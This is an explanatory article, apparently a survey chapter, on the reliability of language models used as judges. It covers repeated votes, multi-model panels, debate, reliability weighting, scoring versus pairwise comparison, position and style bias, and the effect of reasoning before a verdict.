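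### What repeated votes can fix

Suppose each run gives the judge's usual verdict with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The majority of three runs gives that verdict with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

which is about 95% when $p$ is 86%. Votes help much less on close pairs. When $p$ is 55%, eleven votes produce the usual verdict only 63% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 270.

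In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run verdict 86.6% of the time, but three runs raised this only to about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. The formula overestimates the improvement here because 86.6% is an average over very different questions. About half had a flip rate below 10%, and on those, three runs were enough for 95%. The rest needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 fell short of 95%. Giving every pair the same number of runs is therefore wasteful. A few runs will settle most pairs, and the evaluator can use the remaining calls on the others. If a pair is still split six to five after 11 runs, recording the split is more informative than declaring a winner.

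All these percentages measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge picks the better text in only 40% of runs, the majority of eleven runs picks it 25% of the time, so voting makes the wrong verdict more likely. Voting also amplifies errors from position bias if every vote shows the texts in the same order. In the example with a gap of 0.5 and a lean of 1, eleven votes with the worse text first would choose that text about 80% of the time. Votes should be divided equally between the two orders.

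Yang and colleagues found that taking more votes from the same judge can add little accuracy. They ran Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a test made of answer pairs in which the worse answer often looks attractive. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between errors in different runs was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges, which means that on most questions a judge was either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, so extra votes couldn't change much. The newer MiniMax judges had lower correlations, around 0.7.

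The gains were somewhat larger when Haldar and Hockenmaier asked their three models whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Turning off sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and they describe this as a trade-off between steadiness and performance. Those drops are no bigger than the normal variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that turning off sampling made the judges repeatable without making them more accurate.

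Consistency across repeated runs is also a poor guide to which judge to use. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave a response the same score in all three runs 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. But LLaMA-3-8B's scores agreed less well with human ratings. On mathematics, their correlation with human ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B.

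### When two judges disagree

Yagubyan's two judges had the same most frequent verdict on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both judges chose "A" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge kept its own proportions of verdicts but handed them out at random. GPT-4o-mini chose A on 21 questions and B on eight. GPT-4.1-mini chose A on 17 and B on nine, and called three ties. They would both choose A by chance 42% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.51. Kappa is then $(0.76 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51)$, which comes to 0.51. In other words, the judges achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

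On six of the seven questions where the judges disagreed, at least one judge had a flip rate above 25%. The exception was a question in the "hard" category, where GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini chose B in 45. More votes from the same judges won't resolve a disagreement like that, since each judge chooses its answer consistently.

### Panels

The case for using a panel of judges goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether language models err independently. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations is more plausible. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people.

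The models' errors had an average correlation, $\rho$, of 0.39 on the main dataset. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes for a panel of $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $k = 9$, the result is 2.2, and adding more similar judges could never raise it above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when unanimous.

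Stronger models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from RewardBench 2 and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. On RewardBench 2, the three models averaged 92% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3%. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56.

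| Panel | Test | Equivalent independent votes | Single judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | MNLI | 2.2 | 71.8% (best) | 72.0% |
| Nine models | SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% (best) | 77.7% |
| Nine models | AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% (best) | 88.7% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 | 1.4 | 92% (average) | 93.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4 | 71% (average) | 68.0% |
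| Six frontier and five small models | RewardBench 2 | 3.8 | 78% (average) | 91.5% |
| Six frontier and five small models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.1 | 67% (average) | 71.3% |

The six frontier models in the table are GPT, Claude, Grok and three Gemini models. Adding five small open models made the panel's errors more varied and improved its majority vote on both tests, from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench 2 and from 67.3% to 71.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF. But on RewardBench 2, a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok did better.

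It isn't clear why strong judges share so many errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for question difficulty, as measured by the small models, made little difference. Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key. When a judge is right 92% of the time, even a few wrong labels would make up a large part of its apparent errors, and good judges would all be marked wrong on them.

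A panel still offers some protection against choosing a poor judge. The best judge in Kohli's table is known only with hindsight, and it was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. On MNLI, the panel beat its average member by more than four percentage points. But ten judges' votes on 100 pairs are not 1,000 independent observations. On one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as independent produced a statistically significant winner in 28% of samples where a test that treated each pair as one observation did not.

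Panels also improve consistency only slightly. When Feng and colleagues combined Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B, the panel's rate of order flips on the hard set was 0.245, compared with 0.250 for its best member. For a panel of weaker judges, the rate fell from 0.415 to 0.400. Both gains are small given that a panel needs three times as many calls as a single judge.

### Debates

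In a debate, the judges read one another's arguments before they vote. Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval, a system in which copies of one model play roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised the rate of order flips on the hard set from 0.386 to 0.651. Qwen3-30B got worse on the easy set, but its rate on the hard set fell from 0.649 to 0.518. That improvement is less impressive because the same model's rate was 0.413 without debate in the main experiment. Shortening the debate, changing a role or having the judges speak simultaneously still left the results worse than with no debate.

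Yang and colleagues saw large gains in accuracy when a weak judge debated a strong one. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% on LLMBar, 24 percentage points higher than in the first round. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so skipping the debate would have worked just as well with less computation. Part of the gain may not come from debate, because the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. It didn't log how often this happened.

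### Giving better judges more weight

A simple majority gives a careless judge the same vote as a careful one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves, without human labels. Their method, BT-σ, adds one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

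The judges share one set of text scores, $\theta$, but each judge $k$ has its own $\sigma_k$. When two texts' scores differ by 2, a judge with $\sigma_k = 1$ favours the higher-scoring text with probability 88%, and a judge with $\sigma_k = 4$ does so with probability 62%. The method fits the scores and the $\sigma_k$ values together to the judges' probabilities, which it reads directly from the models and averages over both orders of the texts. Judges whose preferences fit poorly with any single ranking get a large $\sigma_k$ and have less influence on the scores.

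Qian and colleagues tried this with eight small open models on the news summaries in SummEval. Averaging the judges' probabilities gave a rank correlation with human scores of 0.452, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave 0.494, and BT-σ gave 0.505. The best judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on its own. Weighting the judges with BT-σ therefore worked about as well as using the best one alone, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best.

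The estimated weights had a correlation of 0.90 with the judges' internal consistency, measured by freedom from cycles, and 0.72 with their agreement with people. A judge that is consistently wrong can therefore receive a large weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the jury consistently prefers longer answers, the final ranking may also favor them, and that no method of this kind can distinguish a biased majority from a correct one without some correct answers to check against.

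## Scoring texts separately or comparing them side by side

An evaluator can have the judge score each text alone and prefer the one with the higher score, instead of asking it to compare the two directly. Neither text can influence the other's score, so there is no order effect between them. Cycles are also impossible because scores always form a ranking, though it may include ties. Scoring also requires fewer calls. Six answers need six calls, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 30.

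Scoring texts separately hides small differences between them, and the scores can drift. The judge has nothing to compare each text against, so its standard for a 4 may be more lenient on one question than on the next. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also reports position bias in judges that score with a rubric, so order within the scoring instructions can matter too. A side-by-side comparison needs no scale and picks up small differences, including some that shouldn't affect the judgment.

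### How often the two formats disagree

Feng and colleagues tested this on the two answer sets in Sage. They had each judge score every answer twice and averaged the two scores. The table shows, for six of the 13 judges, the share of pairs in which the answer with the higher average also won the comparison.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.777 | 0.415 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.702 | 0.338 |
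| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.685 | 0.325 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.615 | 0.403 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.531 | 0.202 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.462 | 0.384 |

GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement on both sets, but even its rate on the hard set is below the 50% expected from picking between two answers at random. Judges' scores are unlikely to directly contradict their own comparisons that often, so most of the mismatches are probably pairs with equal scores and a winner in the comparison. That would also explain why Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most stable judge when the order changes, came only eighth on the hard set, since a judge can reliably separate close answers side by side and still give them all the same score.

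Feng and colleagues suggest that scoring relies on a poorly calibrated internal scale, while a comparison gives the judge something concrete to measure against. On this view the comparison is the better of the two verdicts, but some of Yagubyan's results point the other way. Even with 50 scores averaged for each answer, the mean gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge's scores differed significantly overall between the two models' answers. In comparisons, both judges still favoured one answer on nearly every question. Questions with tiny score gaps often had high flip rates, so at least some of those winners reflect very little. (With 29 questions, the significance test could easily miss a small real difference.)

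### TrustJudge

*TrustJudge*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to reduce both this conflict and the conflicts among comparisons, mainly by using the judge's probabilities as well as its final answer.

It measures both conflicts between scores and comparisons and violations of transitivity, as defined earlier. A pair also counts as a conflict if one format gives a tie and the other does not. A set of four or five answers counts as a violation if any three of them break transitivity, whether through wins or ties.

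A five-point score loses information because the judge reports only one number. Suppose the judge gives text A a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%, and text B a 4 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%. The most likely score is 4 for both, although the probabilities clearly favour A.

The remedy for scores has three steps. The judge first scores the text on a 100-point scale. The software then reads the probability of every possible score and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. Finally it takes the average score, weighted by probability, and converts it back to the original range:

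$$S' = \sum_j s_j \, P(s_j)$$

Even on the five-point scale, this average would separate the two texts above, at 4.4 and 3.6.

For comparisons, *TrustJudge* averages the judge's probabilities over both orders and chooses the most likely of the three outcomes, rather than calling a tie whenever the orders conflict. Suppose the judge gives A 60%, B 30% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and A 35%, B 55% and a tie 10% when B comes first. The averages are 47.5% for A, 42.5% for B and 10% for a tie, so A wins. A second version uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, and keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity.

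*TrustJudge* tested these methods on answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions and 500 difficult user questions from Arena-Hard. Each cell shows the rate before and after applying the methods. For comparisons, the "before" figures count conflicting orders as ties, and the "after" figures use averaged probabilities.

| Judge | Score-comparison conflicts | Sets of five with a transitivity violation | Comparisons matching the reference verdict |
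|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Both changes improved scoring. With Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 17.1% with probability weighting, 17.9% with the 100-point scale, and 14.9% with the full method. But GPT-4o's scores and comparisons still conflicted on more than one pair in five. Conflicts were much more common with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained for step-by-step reasoning, and fell only from 58.8% to 49.3%.

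Much of the fall in transitivity violations probably comes from having fewer ties. Most of the original violations involved ties, and a chain of ties can be sensible, as Brocai and Becker's half-point example showed. Removing ties eliminates these violations even if some of the new winners are wrong. It also tends to raise the match with the reference verdicts, because when a reference verdict has a winner, a tie never matches it but a guess does half the time. The method is still worthwhile for anyone who needs a winner and has access to the probabilities, since it requires no extra calls.

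*TrustJudge* also used its scores to choose training examples for two small models. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way had a win rate of 24.2% on a standard test, compared with 20.9% when five-point scores were used to choose the examples. The gain over the model before this training was 16.21 points, which the paper mistakenly describes as the gain over the five-point baseline.

Another option is to train the judge to be consistent across formats. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards a judge during training when its scores and comparisons match. But this agreement doesn't show which format was right, and judges make different mistakes in each.

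### How comparison draws attention to style

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing two texts side by side amplifies a judge's existing biases, such as a preference for long answers or an authoritative tone. They had the same judges score answers separately and compare them in pairs, using MT-Bench, with 1,131 human judgments on ordinary answers, and the adversarial part of LLMBar, with 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction.

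In one of the adversarial pairs, the instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis and several other uses, while the second describes one robotic vacuum cleaner. People preferred the second because the instruction asked for a single example. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the two answers, it chose the first for its breadth.

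The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human choice. Jeong and colleagues' own method, PRePair, is explained below.

| Judge | LLMBar: scores | LLMBar: comparison | LLMBar: PRePair | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: comparison | MT-Bench: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.5% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
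| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

All four judges did better with scores on the adversarial pairs, and all but Llama-3.1-8B did better with comparisons on the ordinary ones. On the adversarial pairs, the gap between the two methods was 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and only two for GPT-4o, so stronger judges seem to lose less accuracy there when they compare texts side by side.

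Jeong and colleagues had a judge write out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then read its explanations for 100 verdicts in which it chose the worse answer. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with that answer.

PRePair (pointwise reasoning within pairwise evaluation) therefore separates the analysis from the choice. The judge first sees the instruction with answer A alone and explains how good the answer is. It does the same for answer B in a separate call. It then sees both answers and both explanations, and picks the better answer. In the vacuum-cleaner example, GPT-3.5-Turbo now pointed out that the first answer gave several examples when the instruction asked for one, and chose the second.

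Across six judges, PRePair raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs by an average of 11 percentage points over plain comparison. The paper's figure of 24.48% is the average relative gain. Asking for a separate explanation of each answer while both were visible helped much less for most judges, which suggests that the gain comes from seeing one answer at a time. For GPT-4o, though, the two versions did equally well, and PRePair improved on plain comparison by only 0.3 points. On ordinary pairs, PRePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points each. The extra calls are manageable when there are many comparisons, since the judge can reuse its analysis of each text, so six texts need only six analyses for all 15 pairs.

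LLMBar's adversarial answers are attractive in several ways at once, so these results don't isolate tone or length. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) changed the style directly. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer without changing its facts. One rewrite was more assertive, one was wordier and more complex, and one was more flattering. On average, a rewrite reversed the preference about 35% of the time when judges compared the answers side by side, but only 9% of the time when they scored them separately. The three styles had nearly the same effect. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

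A low rate of reversals could mean only that the scores are too coarse to reflect a change. When Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges two answers that followed every formatting instruction equally well, the judges tied 85% to 93% of the pairs when scoring the answers separately and 2% to 7% when comparing them side by side. Those ties were correct, but a judge that gave every answer the same score would also produce them.

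A further test makes this explanation less likely. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that broke one, two or all three formatting instructions and made them more assertive. Judges comparing answers side by side became much worse at identifying the one that followed the instructions, especially when the other broke only one or two. Judges scoring answers separately remained about as accurate as before, so their scores reflected real differences in quality. But formatting rules are easy to check, and scoring might be less accurate when the differences are subtler.

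Style can also affect rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons. A ranking based on scores changed less.

### Self-preference and language

Some judges favour their own answers. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer 500 Arena-Hard questions and judge one another's answers in pairs. They compared each model's rating of its own answers with the other judges' ratings. The difference ranged from −38% for GPT-4o, which underrated itself, to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. Treating the other judges as the standard is convenient but risky. When Zhang and colleagues used one version of their method for pulling judges towards a consensus, the judges agreed more with one another, but their average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.65 to 0.51.

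Judges can also prefer one language over another. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges, including GPT-5.1, to choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, which means they preferred English answers. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always preferred English, but M-Prometheus-14B preferred the question's language. Familiarity with the text, measured by perplexity, explained only part of the preference.

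Neither study shows that comparison makes these biases worse, because neither tested scoring texts separately. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier work found lower scores for answers in languages with less training data, so switching to separate scoring wouldn't remove the language bias.

### The case for comparison

The clearest evidence for comparing texts side by side comes from choosing the best of several answers to the same question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both separately and side by side. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 59.8% of the pairs tied when it scored the answers separately. When it compared them side by side, 3.9% tied.

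Landesberg measured the effect of these ties using recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves. Recovery is 0% for a judge that guesses and 100% for one that always picks the better answer. GPT-5 reached 21.1% when it scored answers separately and 61.2% when it compared them side by side. Some pairs tied on GPT-5's scores even though one answer had a higher reference rating. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

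These figures include 500 easy pairs with one deliberately unhelpful answer, and the study takes its reference ratings from an earlier project without checking them. The gains were less consistent when GPT-5 chose among four answers. Still, the result shows that a 100-point scale doesn't guarantee fine distinctions if the evaluator reads only the number the judge writes. *TrustJudge* avoids this by using the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores.

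Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, looks at ranking whole systems over many questions. More questions average out some of the noise in a judge's scores, but they can't remove the judge's particular liking for one system. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of the ranking is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance that arises because judges disagree about particular systems. A value of 1 would mean that every judge ranks the systems identically, though they could all be wrong.

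With six current judges, the limit for scores was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the questions. The limit for comparisons against a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, was 0.986, but that part of the study was small, with 11 systems, 19 questions and four judges. Without the models from 2023, that estimate falls to between 0.95 and 0.97, and its margin of error extends down to 0.82, so the advantage of comparisons over the best set of scored questions is uncertain.

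Side-by-side comparison also brought back position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answers came first than when they came second. Anand collected 53 published claims of improved win rates, and the median improvement was 7.0 points. An evaluation that always shows the new system first could therefore produce an improvement of that size from position bias alone.

### Choosing a format

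Some purposes require scores, because a comparison can show which of two essays is better but not whether either deserves to pass. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) recommends scoring where the level of quality matters, as in grading, feedback to students and reward modelling. It links comparison with collecting preferences. Better instructions can make scores more useful. On the same MT-Bench questions, Anand raised the reliability limit from 0.62 to 0.80 by replacing a general five-point rubric with the benchmark's own prompt, a ten-point scale and reference answers for technical questions.

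A strong judge that compares answers in both orders is usually the better option for choosing between close answers. *UDA*, by Zhang and colleagues, cites a test in which GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time with comparisons and 88.0% with scores, while smaller models tended to do better with scores. Size isn't a dependable guide, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with comparisons on ordinary answers, so testing both formats on some pairs where the better answer is known is worthwhile. Those pairs should include polished but wrong answers if the judge is likely to be given them, for example because developers are tuning their models to get favorable judgments. Scores or PRePair are safer in that case, particularly with a weaker judge.

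With many texts, an evaluator can combine the formats. Comparing every pair among 50 texts in both orders takes 2,450 calls, but scoring all 50 and then comparing only the top five in the same way takes 70. If coarse scores leave eight texts tied at the top, the evaluator should compare all eight, which brings the total to 106.

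## Asking the judge to reason before its verdict

A judge can answer "A" or "B" immediately, or it can first write out its reasoning, which is called chain-of-thought. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a judge that answers immediately can do very little calculation to compare two long texts. Writing out its reasoning first allows more. The judge can work through a sum or check an answer against the instruction, then refer back to what it found.

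Written reasoning can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. Each token depends on the ones before it, so once a judge has written that the first answer is more thorough, a verdict for the first answer becomes more likely. The written reasons may also have little to do with the verdict. GPT-4's choice between two lists of Japanese etiquette tips depended on which came first, but it gave the same reason for choosing either one. Jeong and colleagues read judges' explanations and found that judges often described an answer's fault correctly but still chose that answer.

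Tests of whether reasoning helps have produced conflicting results, partly because they read the judge's verdict in different ways.

### The most likely verdict and the average

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two ways of reading a verdict from the judge's probabilities. The first takes the most likely score or choice (the mode). The second takes the probability-weighted average of all the options (the mean), as *TrustJudge* does with scores.

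The two can disagree about the winner. Suppose a judge scores text A on a nine-point scale and is unsure whether its main claim is true. It gives an 8 with probability 45%, a 4 with probability 30% and a 3 with probability 25%. It gives text B a 6 with probability 70% and a 7 with probability 30%. The most likely scores are 8 for A and 6 for B, so A wins. The averages are

$$0.45 \times 8 + 0.30 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 3 = 5.55 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.70 \times 6 + 0.30 \times 7 = 6.3 \quad \text{for B},$$

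so B wins. The most likely score ignores the 55% chance that A is poor.

If the judge writes an explanation first, the most likely explanation might begin by calling A accurate and detailed. The judge then gives A an 8 with near certainty, so A's average is also close to 8 and A wins under both methods. The probabilities no longer reflect the judge's uncertainty about the claim, although nothing has resolved it. Wang and colleagues call this effect sharpening.

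Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging. The judges used three formats, in which they scored each text alone, scored both texts in one prompt, or chose the better text without scoring. In the last two formats, they saw each pair in both orders. The test pairs came from RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code, and from MT-Bench, where accuracy was measured on the 1,132 pairs whose human raters all agreed. A judge earned one point for choosing the correct winner and half a point for a tie.

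The average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. Each case is one judge using one format, with or without reasoning, on MT-Bench or one of RewardBench's four categories. When the judges scored each text separately, without reasoning, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Ties account for nearly all of that gain. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the average scores were right 72% of the time. An extra 22 percentage points on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 points overall, close to the full difference of 4.0. When the most likely scores differed, they were about as accurate as the averages.

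A finer, 99-point scale made the average no more accurate for Llama and slightly less accurate for GPT-4o. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an average of 12% of GPT-4o's probability was missing when it scored RewardBench responses on this scale without reasoning.

When a judge compares two texts in both orders, most of the gain from using averages instead of the most likely verdict comes from combining the orders before picking a winner. Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench with Llama, which reasoned first and could call ties. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took Llama's most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two. It was 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities over both orders and then took the most likely verdict, and 73.2% when they used averages throughout.

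### What a short explanation did to accuracy

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench with the averaging method. In each cell, the first figure is for judges that wrote a brief explanation, and the second is for judges that did not.

| Judge | Scoring each text alone | Scoring both in one prompt | Choosing the better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% → 88.0% | 87.1% → 87.6% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
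| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% → 79.3% | 72.1% → 76.8% | 74.2% → 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% → 72.1% | 68.1% → 71.0% | 63.9% → 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% → 75.2% | 70.5% → 70.8% | 69.7% → 48.8% |

Every judge scored more accurately on RewardBench without the explanation. Across both tests, leaving it out helped in 30 of the 40 scoring cases that used the average. When the judges scored each text on its own on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation added a mean of 6.5 points when Wang and colleagues used the average score, but only 1.4 points when they used the most likely score. This fits the idea of sharpening, since a judge's uncertainty is useful only to a method that takes it into account.

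GPT-4o's probabilities were also less spread out when it explained itself first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its scores for single texts on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When it chose between texts, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so GPT-4o was almost always practically certain after explaining itself.

The three small judges were worse at choosing between two texts when they didn't explain their reasoning first. Without the explanation, Prometheus-2's accuracy fell to 48.8% on RewardBench and to 33.4% on MT-Bench, which is worse than guessing. Its training examples included written feedback, so a verdict alone may be too different from what it learned to produce. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is harder for a judge than scoring one, and that reasoning helps a weak judge more than the resulting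 loss of uncertainty hurts it. All three judges did better when they scored both texts in one prompt without an explanation than when they explained their reasoning and then chose.

Leaving out the explanation raised GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better text from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench, but lowered it from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. Both differences are statistically significant, so the results don't support a general rule against explanations, even for this one judge.

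On MT-Bench, the explanation also made GPT-4o's probabilities worse, even though it improved its choices. Wang and colleagues measured the squared difference between the judge's probability and the average human vote, this time including pairs on which people disagreed. If 60% of people prefer A, a judge that is certain of A has an error of 0.16, and one that gives A 65% has an error of 0.0025. GPT-4o's average error was 0.136 with an explanation and 0.101 without. Asking for an explanation therefore suits an evaluator who only needs winners on questions like these, but not one who wants to know how close each comparison was.

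GPT-4o showed a related trade-off when it ranked whole lists of answers. Its accuracy on MT-Bench was 86.8% when it ranked the answers directly and 83.7% when it first had to write a verdict for every pair. But the direct rankings depended more on the order in which the answers appeared.

These experiments used one prompt per format, and the explanations were short. The judge wrote only its most likely explanation each time. Sampling several explanations and averaging the verdicts might restore some of the lost uncertainty, because different explanations would lead to different scores. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

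### Judges trained to reason

Some newer models are trained to reason at length before they answer, which may be quite different from adding a few sentences of explanation on request. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, which can run with this "thinking" mode on or off. The models chose between the two answers in each RewardBench pair, with the answers presented in both orders.

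Thinking raised average accuracy by about ten points at every model size. For the largest model, Qwen3-4B, the study also tested several ways of improving the judge with thinking turned off. The table gives accuracy averaged over RewardBench's four categories and computation relative to the plain prompt.

| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Average accuracy | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 1.0 |
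| Combining several runs | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning before the verdict gained 10.5 points for less than twice the computation, while adding seven examples to the prompt gained 4.5 points for about eight times as much. Reasoning probably increases the wait for a verdict by more than it increases computation, because a model can read a long prompt in parallel but has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

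The benefit varied widely by task. On mathematics and code, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, and on difficult chat questions it rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. On ordinary chat it rose by only one point, from 95.1%. On safety, accuracy was 87.7% with thinking, but 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, since judging safety means applying a specific policy and the rubric spelled that policy out, for example by defining a proper refusal and penalising refusals of harmless requests.

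Qwen3-0.6B was too weak for the task even with thinking on, scoring 46.6% on difficult chat and 48.1% on safety. Some of its verdicts were unreadable. If those counted as errors, it was right on about half of the rest, which is what guessing would give.

The conflict with Wang and colleagues is smaller than it looks. The Qwen3 judges were small and had to choose between two answers, a situation in which Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning helped. The size of the gain also depends on how the verdict is read. When Llama-3.1-8B chose between texts on RewardBench, an explanation added 10.0 points with the most likely verdict but only 5.6 with the average. Jayarao and colleagues read the verdict from the judge's text, so their gain might have been smaller if they had used the probabilities of the judge without thinking.

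The length and quality of the reasoning probably explain some of the remaining difference. When Llama scored answers about mathematics and code one at a time, a brief explanation lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2%, whereas thinking gave Qwen3-4B its largest gain in the same category. These two results also differ in format and model, so they can't establish whether the reasoning explains the difference. A direct test would have one judge use both kinds of reasoning in the same format and read its probabilities each time.

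Feng and colleagues included two judges trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. JudgeLRM-3B flipped more often than the model it started from, but the larger JudgeLRM-7B flipped less often than its own starting model, at a rate of 0.643 on Sage's hard set compared with 0.815. Feng and colleagues suggest that the 7B model could use reasoning to overcome noise in the training data and the 3B model could not.

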